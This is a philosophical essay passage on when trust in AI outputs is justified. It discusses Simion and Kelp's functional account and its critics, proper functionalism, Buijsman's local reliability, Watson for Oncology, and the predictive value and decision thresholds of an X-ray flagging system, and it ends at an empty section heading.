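Four philosophers criticised the account in a journal symposium, and Kelp and Simion (2024) answered them in *Trustworthy AI*.

Fei Song defends the goodwill requirement. In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), she argues that the proper object of trust is the whole network around an AI, including its designers, the company that makes it, and social and legal institutions. The network is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the people and organisations involved are trustworthy. She also objects that if trust is the kind of reliance that can end in betrayal, Simion and Kelp's account absurdly implies that an AI could betray someone.

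Kelp and Simion doubt that this is absurd. They suggest that a failure can be a betrayal, not just a disappointment, when some norm entitled you to expect the performance, and that an AI's functions supply such norms. But breaking a norm of this kind doesn't seem to be enough for betrayal. A washing machine that floods the kitchen has failed to work as it should, and its owner may be furious, but few people would say it had betrayed the owner.

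Their reply to the network proposal is stronger. A network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and all the machines are reliable, so goodwill and reliability are not enough. They could still be part of what people should look for. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) have since reworked the network account in *Beyond the algorithm*.

Dong-yong Choi questions whether having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman whose mind is devoted to navigating vehicles and whose skill at navigating keeps her alive. She has the equivalent of both kinds of function, yet she has no obligation to navigate. Choi sees no reason to treat the AI in a satellite navigation device differently. Kelp and Simion answer that a thing with a function is not obliged to fulfil it in all circumstances. A navigation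 device that nobody installs breaches no obligation, because it is only required to guide drivers when it is working normally in normal conditions. This reply clarifies what the obligation requires but does not explain why there is one. Kelp and Simion could say that the device "should" work only in the sense in which a heart should beat. That claim is unobjectionable, but it makes being trustworthy sound much like being in good working order.

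Choi also argues that trustworthiness can go beyond obligation. If two devices are equally disposed to navigate but only one has an obligation to do so, the other seems at least as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that most philosophical accounts of supererogation, or doing more than duty requires, still include some kind of obligation to do the extra good. Where there is no such obligation, they think the extra good makes no difference to trustworthiness. For example, a nursery that gives children a sticker every Friday is no more trustworthy than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. This is plausible for stickers, but they are an addition to a service that both nurseries are already obliged to provide. One of Choi's devices has no obligation to navigate at all, yet drivers could still rely on it to get home.

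J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that a system can perform a bad function well. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. It may do this very well while spreading conspiracy theories, and Simion and Kelp's account then seems to imply that it is maximally trustworthy. Carter presents the problem as a dilemma. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only functions of representing the world accurately, such as detecting tumours. But then they could not call AlphaCode, an AI that writes computer programs, either trustworthy or untrustworthy, because its function is to produce useful code.

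Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching. They compare it with a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. His reliability at this counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member, though what he does is abhorrent. Moral norms may require people to modify the recommender or stop using it, but in Kelp and Simion's view those norms do not affect how trustworthy it is.

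Nyrup proposes instead that an AI's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practices it takes part in, particularly where it plays a role like a human's. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines have taken over roles from people too, and that it would be odd to hold a welding robot to moral norms. They also doubt that the proposal excludes the recommender, which might serve the purpose of its own practice perfectly.

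Their position is consistent but has two drawbacks. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but his victims have no reason to rely on him. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI therefore needs to know more than that it is trustworthy. She has to find out what its function is and whether she shares the goal. The reply also weakens the explanation of the policy lists. If moral norms have no bearing on trustworthiness, justice and safety belong on a list only when they help the AI do whatever keeps it in existence, and an unjust system can stay in existence because it sells well.

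### Proper functionalism

Other philosophers have used the idea of proper function to explain knowledge. Alvin Plantinga uses it to explain *warrant*, his name for whatever distinguishes knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes one of his main arguments against reliabilism. In it, a man named Sam has a brain lesion that gives him mostly false beliefs, but one of the processes it sets off makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. That process always produces a true belief, yet Sam does not seem to know that he has a lesion. According to Plantinga, this is because the belief results from a malfunction.

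As a first approximation, Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant if and only if it meets four conditions. The faculties that produced it are working properly, their purpose is to produce true beliefs, and the believer is in the kind of environment they were designed for. Their design plan is also good, meaning that the beliefs they form in that environment are very likely to be true. A design plan specifies how something is supposed to respond in various circumstances and for what purpose. Plantinga thinks our design plan comes from God, while Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham give evolutionary accounts.

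Plantinga later refined the condition about the environment. He imagined that someone had towed away and destroyed his Chevrolet van without his knowledge, and that he had meanwhile won another in a contest. His belief that he owns a Chevrolet van is true, but only by luck, although nothing is wrong with his faculties or with Earth as a place to use them. He concluded that the immediate circumstances must be favourable too, but has had trouble saying what "favourable" means. Similarly, a new hospital site may be just the sort of place an AI system was built for and still differ in some detail that makes the system's flags misleading.

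Michael Bergmann's related theory of *justification* drops the environmental condition. It therefore fits the common intuition that the demon's victim is justified, since the victim's faculties respond as they should to misleading experiences. But it also makes justification a less useful guide to whether a diagnosis is likely to be correct.

These theories are about minds, so applying them to the invented X-ray system requires treating it as part of the process that produces the doctor's belief, as Goldberg's argument about testimony suggests. The question is then whether the system must also work as its design plan requires, even if the doctor's eyes and reasoning work perfectly.

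### Swampman

The best-known objection to proper functionalism comes from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and accidentally rearranges the tree's molecules into a perfect copy of him. This Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would have. Ernest Sosa argued that Swampman could soon have warranted beliefs, perhaps immediately. But nobody designed him and he did not evolve, so it seems that he has no design plan and that nothing in him can function properly or improperly.

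*In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, by Boyce and Moon, collects several variations, of which Richard Feldman's is the closest to software. Two scientists build a creature called Igor and forget to make him consider several examples before he generalises. Igor then suffers a brain lesion that makes him look for more examples, so he reasons well because he is not working as designed. Feldman saw no reason to deny that Igor's conclusions are warranted. The case would be similar if a programming error happened to make the X-ray system more accurate. It is hard to believe that the doctor would know more about her patients if someone corrected the error and the system got worse.

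Defenders of proper functionalism have given several answers. Plantinga and Graham doubt that Swampman is possible, and suggest that if he is, he might acquire proper functions in some other way. Kenneth Boyce and Plantinga suggest that his beliefs are true only by luck, like Plantinga's belief about the van. Bergmann argues that people who think Swampman's beliefs are justified are tacitly treating him as a properly functioning human. Boyce and Moon disagree, because they still have the intuition when they remind themselves that Swampman has no design plan.

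Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, looks for sources of function other than God and natural selection. One option is a generalised theory of selection, on which something can acquire a function because a process kept it over alternatives, even if nothing reproduced. Another is the organisational theory, on which a part has a function if it helps maintain a complex system and thereby itself. Both require some history, so Swampman would have no functions in his first instant but could soon acquire them. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that the organisational theory assigns functions to things that have none, and that three attempts to repair it fail.

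The generalised theory of selection fits machine learning rather well. Training keeps the changes to a network's settings that reduce its errors, so a trained network arguably has a function that no programmer wrote into it. But training selects for agreement with the labels on the examples, so if the labels are wrong, the network's function is to reproduce the mistakes.

Boyce and Moon answer the objection by challenging the intuition behind it. They think people credit Swampman with knowledge because they assume that if one creature's belief has warrant, so does the same belief formed in the same way by another creature in a similar environment. In their counterexample, a human named Billy has a birth defect that makes him believe that a red ball ceases to exist when it rolls behind a screen, although human infants naturally expect hidden objects to go on existing. Zork is an alien from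 a planet where certain red spheres really do vanish when an observer looks away, and his species naturally expects this. Billy and Zork watch the same sphere on Zork's planet and form the same true belief through physically identical processes. Boyce and Moon judge that Zork knows the sphere has gone and Billy does not, and that proper function or species membership must make the difference.

A reliabilist could offer another explanation, that perhaps people are comparing how reliable each tendency was where it was acquired. Billy's would have misled him on Earth, while Zork's served him well on the planet where he grew up. Even if Boyce and Moon are right about knowledge, their argument has little bearing on whether someone else could reasonably rely on Billy. An experimenter who had tested him on hundreds of red spheres on that planet could use his reactions to predict the next one.

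### The engineers behind the machine

People often explain trust in a machine as trust in those who made it. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, calls the relationship "linear but indirect", because users rely directly on artefacts and, through them, on engineers. When an artefact fails, people can lose trust in the engineers too. In 1907 a bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed dozens of workers. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended a known method of construction beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and the disaster damaged public confidence in the whole profession. After more recent failures, such as Volkswagen's diesel scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people also distrusted companies and government regulators.

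In *Trust in Technological Systems* (2011), Nickel argues that trust in the makers of a product does not fully explain trust in the product. When you turn the key in a car, you rely on the ignition to fire, not on Honda's employees to fire it. He also objects that the explanation applies equally to buses and bannisters, so it cannot account for anything special about trust in automation. The first objection seems sound, though a driver can rely on both the ignition and the people who made it. The second matters only if there is something special about trust in automation to explain.

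Nickel proposes instead that people can trust artefacts directly, because they feel entitled to a certain performance. If a vending machine fails to register your coin, frustration makes sense because the coin is supposed to work as money, but you have no reason to be angry with the same coin if you bet on heads and it lands tails. This entitlement is weaker than a legal right and need not involve accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

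*Trust in engineering* suggests two conditions for a user to have good grounds for trusting an automated system with a task. First, if she knew the reasons that influenced the system and thought about them rationally, she would recognise them as relevant and strong given her own interests. Second, she must have reason to expect the system to perform adequately, which could come from her own experience, the judgement of equally competent colleagues, or the designers' commitment to take her interests into account. For example, a company might filter job applications with an AI that ignores sex, age and name. A recruiter who thinks that fairness requires affirmative action could find that the system works against her values, however well it performs by its designers' standards.

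Under these conditions, the designers' commitment is only one possible source of support, so Nickel's theory depends less on design than his picture of engineers standing behind machines suggests. The condition about reasons is also hard to apply to a neural network. The doctor can ask whether she would accept the system's reasons for flagging a film only if the system has reasons in some sense, and even then she may never learn what they are.

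### Instruments and experts

Scientists trust an instrument because they know the process or principles behind it, and they could trust a deep learning model, a large neural network trained on examples, for the same reason. Duede argues that the model can't be trusted in the way an instrument is, or in the way a human expert is.

Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas frees an electron, which frees others in a cascade that the device can detect. Under the right conditions, the charge must form. Users can justifiably trust such an instrument without fully understanding the process, as long as they have good reason to think that a stable physical process connects the instrument with what it measures. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes when nobody could explain how lenses magnified.

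Other instruments depend on theory. A computer simulation solves equations by mathematical methods, and scientists know the principles behind those methods and when they apply. The simulation may be too long for anyone to check, but a person could in principle carry out each step by hand and explain why it was legitimate.

Although a deep learning model runs on a physical computer, Duede argues that its outputs depend on the mathematical function it has learned, and that no law of nature guarantees that this function will respond correctly to the world. Scientists can write the function down and calculate its results, but they cannot identify the general rules it applies, if there are any, or say where those rules stop working.

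Experts, unlike instruments, have reasons for their claims. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. In Duede's view, those grounds are acceptable only because someone has evaluated the proof itself. Even if a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them in this way. Methods for explaining individual outputs estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and people must then guess what the model was responding to. Scientists do not usually have to infer a colleague's reasons so indirectly.

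Duede thinks the scientific successes of deep learning show that reliance on it can be justified. He also thinks that researchers are developing a new kind of justification by studying the models through observation and experiment, as they would study anything else in nature.

A reliabilist can accept most of this, but the contrast with instruments is less sharp than it looks. People long relied on mercury thermometers because they had observed that mercury's expansion correlated with temperature, and the physical process gave them a reason to expect the correlation to continue. Two neural networks, however, can score equally well in tests and behave very differently in use. The thermometer's advantage is therefore that its past performance is a better guide to its future performance. This is a difference in the evidence for reliability, and a reliabilist need not treat it as a separate source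 of justification.

### Three test cases

The disagreements are easier to see in particular cases. In the first case, a careful team builds and tests the X-ray system at one hospital, and a second hospital installs it. The second hospital uses different X-ray machines, so the system finds only 60 per cent of collapsed lungs there instead of 95 per cent, missing 80 of 200 patients with the condition instead of 10.

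In another case, radiologists notice that a score inside the network, which its developers had ignored, rises on films of patients with broken ribs. They compare the score with CT scans of several thousand patients and find that it detects broken ribs as well as an experienced radiologist, although nobody designed or trained the system to do this.

The remaining case is a video recommender that keeps people watching much longer than is good for them. A viewer takes its recommendations as a sign that the videos are worth her time.

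The table extends proper functionalism from minds to machines and shows Plantinga's version.

| Account | Well-designed system fails at a new site | System reliable at a task nobody designed it for | System reliably serves an end hostile to its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | Belief in its outputs is not justified there | Justified | Justified about what will hold her attention, but not about what is worth watching |
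| Simion and Kelp | Less trustworthy, if the new site counts as normal conditions | Neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy until the task becomes a function | Trustworthy at keeping people watching |
| Proper functionalism | No warrant, because the environment is wrong | No warrant until the system acquires the function | No warrant, because the system does not aim at truth |
| Trust in the engineers | Reasonable only if they vouched for its use there | No basis for trust, because nobody vouched for this use | Misplaced, because they do not serve her interests |
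| Trust based on known principles | Not justified at either site | Not justified | Not justified |

The last row is the same for all three systems because they are all neural networks. Duede thinks no deep learning model can meet this requirement, so the requirement cannot help a hospital tell a good model from a bad one.

Simion and Kelp's verdict on the system at the second hospital depends on which conditions count as normal. If that hospital's machines fall outside normal conditions, the system breaches no obligation and remains fully trustworthy even though it misses 80 patients. Simion and Kelp would probably say that ordinary hospitals are normal conditions for a medical AI, but their account does not explain how to decide this. Reliabilists face a similar problem when they decide which cases to count, but they at least have a clear reason to count the second hospital's patients when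 the question is whether its doctors should believe the flags.

The broken ribs are the hardest case for design-dependence accounts. In a passage Choi quotes, Kelp and Simion say that trustworthiness is not at issue when Ann habitually buys coffee at her local shop, because she has no obligation to do so. The rib score is in the same position when the radiologists finish their tests. If hospitals come to value it and vendors keep it for that reason, it will acquire an etiological function, but it may be no more accurate than before. It seems strange that the doctors' grounds for relying on it should improve only then. Such cases are common, because people now use general-purpose language models for many tasks the developers never listed.

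A defender of proper function could reply that testing is a form of selection. The radiologists examined many scores, discarded those that predicted nothing and kept this one because it worked. On the generalised theory of selection, that may be enough to give the score a function almost at once. This reply brings the two views much closer, but only by making the evidence of the score's reliability the source of its function.

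Design-dependence accounts do better with the recommender. On proper functionalism, the fault is that the system's purpose is to hold attention rather than to produce true beliefs about which videos are worth watching. A reliabilist has to specify the belief first and then measure how often beliefs of that kind are true. Both accounts support the same conclusion about the viewer, but someone who knows the system's purpose can be suspicious before anyone measures anything.

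### Design as evidence of reliability

A reliabilist uses facts about design mainly for that early warning. If developers trained the X-ray system only on films of adults, the hospital should doubt its flags on children's films. If the vendor earns money from follow-up scans, the hospital should check whether the system recommends too many. Where there are known principles, they suggest how far a test result extends. These facts all bear on how often the system will be right, so they can serve as reliability indicators without being conditions of justification.

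Nickel also recommends showing users evidence that the makers would suffer an effective sanction if the technology failed, or that independent parties who share the users' values have staked their reputations on it. Users need no skill with probabilities to understand such evidence, and it can make their trust more stable. Someone who joins a social network only because her friends have had no trouble may leave when a friend blames the software for a leak the friend caused by mistake. If she also knew that an independent body had checked the site's privacy standards, she might look into the matter first.

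Such evidence still carries less weight than direct tests. The Quebec bridge collapsed despite Cooper's standing as an engineer. Once the second hospital has compared the system's flags with CT scans of its own patients, it has little reason to discount the 80 missed cases on the grounds that the original design was excellent.

Reliabilists who treat design purely as evidence can explain how often to expect a miss, but they have no norm that a particular miss would violate. Suppose the system finds 95 per cent of collapsed lungs, exactly as advertised, and one of the ten patients it misses has a large collapse that any medical student could see. A reliabilist can say that the error was within the expected rate. The patient may still think that the system should have caught this one, and Simion and Kelp can explain why, since detecting plain cases is part of what such systems are for.

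It also gives no account of what makers owe to users. Nickel argues that respecting people who have important decisions to make requires giving them sound reasons for their trust, even when the technology is trustworthy and they would have used it anyway. A vendor that persuaded the hospital with a fabricated study would wrong the hospital's doctors even if the system later proved excellent. The doctors' complaint would be against the vendor, just as a patient's complaint about a missed diagnosis must be directed at someone who can answer for it.

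## Which cases count and how reliable is reliable enough

The X-ray system that found 95 per cent of collapsed lungs at one hospital found only 60 per cent at another. A company that owned both hospitals could quote either figure, or an average of the two, and each would be true of some set of films. Before anyone can say whether a doctor is justified in believing the system's flag, they have to decide which films to count and how high the rate must be. Goldman left the required rate open.

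### The generality problem

A reliabilist judges a belief by the type of process that produced it, but every process belongs to many types. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She has good eyesight and knows her trees, so she is clearly justified in believing that there is a maple nearby. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. She is also identifying a tree through a solid object, the window pane, and identifying trees through solid objects is usually unreliable. Until reliabilists say which of these types matters, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

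The doctor in the emergency department is in the same position. When she accepts a flag, she is accepting an output of the AI system, a positive output, and a positive output about a patient who was lying down. Outputs of these types can be true at very different rates. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (pneumothorax means a collapsed lung) tested real software on films of patients lying on their backs. The software detected 97.4 per cent of large collapses, where the gap around the lung was wider than 35 mm, but only 44.9 per cent of smaller ones. A clear result from this software is therefore much better evidence against a large collapse than against a small one.

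Conee and Feldman think a solution must pick out the relevant type by a general rule. Choosing a type case by case to fit our intuitions would be like explaining every horse race by saying that the winner was "the suitable type" of horse. The rule must also give believable verdicts without bringing in a different theory, for instance by sorting processes according to whether they use good or bad evidence. After looking for such a rule in common sense, science and the context of the discussion, they call the prospects "worse than bleak". Reliabilists have since proposed several solutions, but according to PhilArchive's summary of the topic, it remains unsettled whether any is satisfactory.

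A hospital can partly avoid the problem by publishing separate rates for large and small collapses, or for different groups of patients. Its doctors still have to decide which rate applies to each patient.

### A small range around the case

Even if everyone agrees that the relevant process is believing what a particular AI system outputs, they still have to decide which inputs to count when measuring reliability. Reliabilists have usually counted every use of a process in the actual world, or in some wider set of possible worlds. Buijsman (2023) argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that almost every AI system would be unreliable on this approach.

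Many possible inputs to an image classifier are meaningless static, and most classifiers cannot answer "I don't know". Classifiers can also get realistic pictures wrong. Buijsman describes an experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong. It classified a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

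Yet people do seem to get justified beliefs when they use such systems on ordinary pictures. Buijsman concludes that, if they do, reliabilists should measure reliability over a smaller range of cases. He thinks this holds for all belief-forming processes. Young birds can recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak, and it would be odd to call that process unreliable because a researcher could fool them with cardboard cut-outs.

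Buijsman restricts the range in two ways. The first restriction concerns content. To assess a flag, you count the films that the system flags and also the films of collapsed lungs that it should have flagged but missed. The other restriction is to inputs that resemble the actual one, allowing for plausible changes. One measure of resemblance that he mentions compares two inputs *x* and *x′* feature by feature:

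distance(*x*, *x′*) = sum over all features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / *m*ₖ

Here *m*ₖ measures how much feature *k* typically varies. Dividing by it stops a feature with a wide spread, such as income, from outweighing one with a narrow spread, such as age.

Buijsman applies this to software that classified faces by gender. It was correct about 99 per cent of the time for white men, but only 65.3 per cent for the group on which it did worst. On his account, a user can be justified in believing its output for a white man's face but not for a face from that group, even if she treats both outputs the same way.

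An opponent could keep the wide range and describe the process more narrowly, as "believing this system about white men's faces". A reliabilist could then count every instance of that process. This is the most serious objection to Buijsman, because the narrower description gives the same verdicts without a new theory of ranges.

He replies that existing solutions to the generality problem do not allow such narrow types. Most of them classify processes by the believer's evidence or by what happens in her mind. Her evidence is always that the AI said so, and she always does the same thing with it, so all her beliefs fall under one broad type. James Beebe's theory does allow narrower types, because it keeps dividing a process as long as some factor affects its reliability. But the division then has no natural end. Someone who adds numbers when asked to multiply them is nearly always wrong, but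 he gets 2 × 2 right. Beebe's method eventually yields the type "adding to solve 2 × 2", which is perfectly reliable. If every process divides this way into a part that is always right and a part that is always wrong, a belief is justified exactly when it is true.

This is a good reply to the existing theories, but a local range faces a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough. If the range is too small, it contains only 2 × 2, and if it is too large, it again includes the scooters doing wheelies. Buijsman accepts that this requires a balance, and sensibly adds that nobody may choose the range by looking at where the process succeeds. His distance measure is also hard to apply to images. Moving an X-ray slightly to one side alters thousands of pixels but nothing of medical interest, while changing a single pixel can sometimes change a classifier's answer.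 The argument does establish that reliabilists need some restriction, though it makes little difference to a doctor whether they call it a smaller range or a narrower type.

Buijsman also requires that local reliability not be accidental. He uses an example from David Henderson and Terence Horgan. A woman named Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow. Today she takes every yellow building for a barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. By chance, all the yellow buildings are real barns, so she is always right, but she hardly seems justified. An AI system that does well on cases like those it trained on is not lucky in this way. Buijsman leaves a full account of the difference to later work.

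### General-purpose models

When a system has one job, that job at least suggests the range of cases on which to judge its reliability. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of jobs, and its makers' intentions don't supply one. Buijsman gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, whose designers were surprised by how many language tasks it could handle.

His restriction on content implies that we can say how reliable such a model is at a given task, but not in general. Even vision models that only name objects are good at recognizing teapots, cats and hammers but poor at recognizing screens and printers. If a hospital found that a general-purpose model drafts discharge letters very well, it would still have little idea how well the model reads X-rays.

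*Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested two AI models on 2,000 films, half of which showed a collapsed lung. Both models were given written instructions on what to look for. One classified 64 per cent of the films correctly. The other found 88 per cent of the collapsed lungs, but only 55 per cent of the films it flagged showed one. The study dates from December 2025 and newer models may do much better, but a hospital would have to test them on this task to find out.

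### Watson for Oncology

A system with a single job can also be reliable in only some settings. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States but not in South Korea or Denmark, and suggests that an algorithm can be only *locally* reliable because of the particular ways people specify, code and maintain it.

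Hospitals got very different results from Watson for Oncology. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) examines a trial at Denmark's leading hospital, where doctors ran 31 virtual patients through the system. About 30 per cent of its recommendations matched Danish best practice, about 30 per cent were somewhat similar, and about 30 per cent were completely different. The developers had based the system on American treatment guidelines and given extra weight to American studies, some of which the Danish doctors considered biased.

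Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) compared the advice of Watson for Oncology with the decisions of specialists at their South Korean hospital for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer (*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*). The specialists' choice was among the system's recommended treatments in 27 cases (41.5 per cent), or in 57 cases (87.7 per cent) if treatments it listed "for consideration" are also counted.

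These results do not quite establish Durán's point, because they measure agreement with local doctors. Tupasela and Di Nucci argue that agreement is poor evidence of quality, since it leaves out what happened to the patients. The system might have been right when it disagreed with Danish doctors, though nobody has shown that it was. Agreement was also above 90 per cent in a study of 103 breast cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, but the hospital's own experts had trained the system.

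The American success is doubtful for another reason. *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (Advisory Board, 2018) describes internal IBM documents, obtained by the news site STAT, that recorded these unsafe recommendations. The system also did not always do badly abroad. According to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, it agreed with a panel of doctors in India on 93 per cent of breast cancers and 96.4 per cent of lung cancers. However, Tupasela and Di Nucci cite a critic who pointed out that the Indian study of breast cancer had excluded many patients and allowed the doctors to revise their choices before the final count.

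Some of the disagreement in Korea arose because the national insurance system did not cover several of the drugs Watson recommended, and because Korean doctors routinely used a combination of drugs that American doctors did not. As with the "criminal" faces, the reliability rate depends on which proposition you test. Watson could have been reliable about what a New York specialist would prescribe but unreliable about what a patient in Incheon should receive.

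### What a flag is worth

Which outputs we count matters even within one hospital. In the invented hospital, 200 of the 10,000 films show a collapsed lung. The system flags 190 of these and misses 10. It clears 9,310 of the other 9,800 films and flags 490. It is therefore right about 9,500 films, or 95 per cent.

However, only 190 of the system's 680 flags are correct, or 28 per cent. A doctor who believes a flag is using a process that is 95 per cent reliable if its type is "accepting the system's outputs", but 28 per cent reliable if its type is "accepting the system's flags". Buijsman's restriction on content gives nearly the same result as the narrower type. It adds the 10 missed films to the 680 flagged ones, and the system is right about 190 of those 690, or 27.5 per cent. When the system clears a film, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

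The narrower type is the one that matters to a doctor looking at a flag. Most flags are false, so a flag alone does not justify her in believing that her patient has a collapsed lung, though it does raise the probability from 2 per cent to 28 per cent.

Flags are mostly false because healthy patients are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the sick patients do. If *r* is the share of patients who have the condition, then

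positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *r*) / (sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*))

Suppose another hospital X-rays more people as a routine precaution, so that only 0.5 per cent of its films show a collapsed lung. Of 20,000 films, 100 show a collapsed lung, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 995 of the other 19,900, so about 9 per cent of its flags are correct. Among badly injured patients, of whom perhaps 20 per cent have a collapsed lung, 83 per cent of its flags would be correct. Both calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay at 95 per cent, so the results differ only because different people are X-rayed.

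The invented rate of 2 per cent is realistic. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, 21 of 940 patients, or 2.2 per cent, had a collapsed lung. Half of the 2,000 films read by the two models showed a collapsed lung, and the models' results would look much worse at these lower rates. One model's flags were correct 55 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent of the films had shown a collapsed lung, about 2.4 per cent of its flags would have been correct, which is barely better than picking films at random.

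A system can also have high overall accuracy without detecting any disease. A program that cleared every film in the invented hospital would be right 98 per cent of the time, more often than the AI. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) uses the same rate of disease to make this point against simple versions of reliabilism. Any model that rarely detects the disease will reliably produce true beliefs, even if its outputs have nothing to do with who is ill.

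Real figures can mislead in this way. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* discusses an emergency department where an AI's reports of no collapsed lung were correct 99.7 per cent of the time. Only 4 of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them. Reporting no collapsed lung for every patient would have been correct 98.8 per cent of the time.

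### When to act on a flag

A flag that does not justify a belief can still justify doing something. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged patient has a collapsed lung. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm, meaning the harm of acting when she does not have one, and *M* the harm of a miss, meaning the harm of failing to act when she does. If the doctor acts, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If she does not, it is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

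*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the action is asking a radiologist for a second look, and a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, so a flag that is correct 28 per cent of the time justifies a second look, and so does one that is correct 9 per cent of the time. For an invasive treatment, such as inserting a chest tube, the two harms might be about equal. The threshold would then be about 50 per cent, and neither flag would justify the treatment by itself.

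Medical researchers use the same relation to work out how people weigh the two kinds of error. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent, but not if it were lower. This implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

They also use it to compare policies. They count the cases a policy catches and subtract its false alarms, each weighted by *F*/*M*. If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the invented hospital's 490 false alarms subtract 24.5 from the 190 collapsed lungs it catches, which leaves 165.5.

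| Policy for 10,000 films | Net benefit if a miss is 20 times worse | Net benefit if the harms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every flag | 165.5 | −300 |
| Act on every film | −290 | −9,600 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

The program that clears every film is 98 per cent accurate, but that accuracy has no value because following the program means never acting. The AI is less accurate but very useful for deciding who needs a second look. But if doctors put a tube into every patient it flagged, they would do more harm than if they switched it off.

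### Whether stakes change justification

On this calculation, stakes affect what a doctor should do. Some philosophers think stakes also affect what she is justified in believing, a view known as *pragmatic encroachment*. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, apply this view to computational reliabilism, which they criticise for not discussing how high the rate of true beliefs must be for a process to count as reliable. They think this threshold rises with the moral stakes.

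Their argument draws on a well-known pair of cases. You drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit a cheque, see long queues, and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember that the bank opens then. In one version a late deposit would mean a small fine, and in the other it would be disastrous. Many people would say that you know the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second, where you ought to check. Yet your memory is equally good in both cases, and the bank does open in both.

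Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a robot that maps radiation for the police. A false belief based on the map could put officers and the public in great danger, so Schmidt and Blatt think an officer's way of forming beliefs from it must produce true beliefs at a very high rate to count as reliable. The people who vouch for this process must also give fuller reasons than they would for a less dangerous use.

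Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that *purists* reject pragmatic encroachment, and they present their conclusions as conditional on it. A purist can say that higher stakes change what you should do but not whether your belief is justified. In both versions of the bank case, you have the same reason to think that the bank will be open, but in the second version that reason is not good enough to act on without checking. Similarly, suppose a researcher counting injuries and a surgeon about to operate both see a flag on a badly injured patient, and the flag has an 83 per cent chance of being correct. It would be strange if only the researcher's belief were justified, when both have the same evidence and the same chance of being wrong.

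The purist must also explain why people say "you don't know that it's open" when a lot depends on it. If stakes don't determine how reliable a process must be, something else must, or the threshold is arbitrary. A purist can reply that justification comes in degrees, as Goldman held, so nobody needs an exact threshold until there is a decision to make.

For a reliabilist, the purist's position seems better, since reliabilism ties justification to truth and the patient's danger has no effect on whether the flag is true. It is also safer in practice. The calculation shows that the worse a miss is, the lower the probability at which a doctor should act. The slogan that higher stakes demand more reliability wrongly suggests that a hospital should ignore flags that are wrong 72 per cent of the time because collapsed lungs are so dangerous. Schmidt and Blatt could avoid this mistake, since they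 want separate limits for false positives and false negatives. The danger of a miss would then raise the standard for believing that a patient is healthy without raising the standard for taking a flag seriously.

Values are harder to keep out of the system itself. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, and many argue that scientists must consider the consequences of error when they decide how much evidence is enough. An AI that flags X-rays typically gives each one a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it raises a flag. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* compared several settings of one system. At the developer's setting of 0.208, the system found 76 per cent of collapsed lungs among hospital inpatients. At 0.079 it found 96 per cent, although the sample was too small to rule out chance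 as the reason for the improvement. The lower setting also flagged more than a quarter of the inpatients who did not have a collapsed lung.

Whoever chooses between these settings is weighing misses against false alarms on behalf of every doctor who uses the system. The developers could instead have the system report a probability, so that each doctor could apply her own threshold. That would be better in principle, but Buijsman notes that it is hard to find a good way to score a model's confidence.

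### Rare but grave errors

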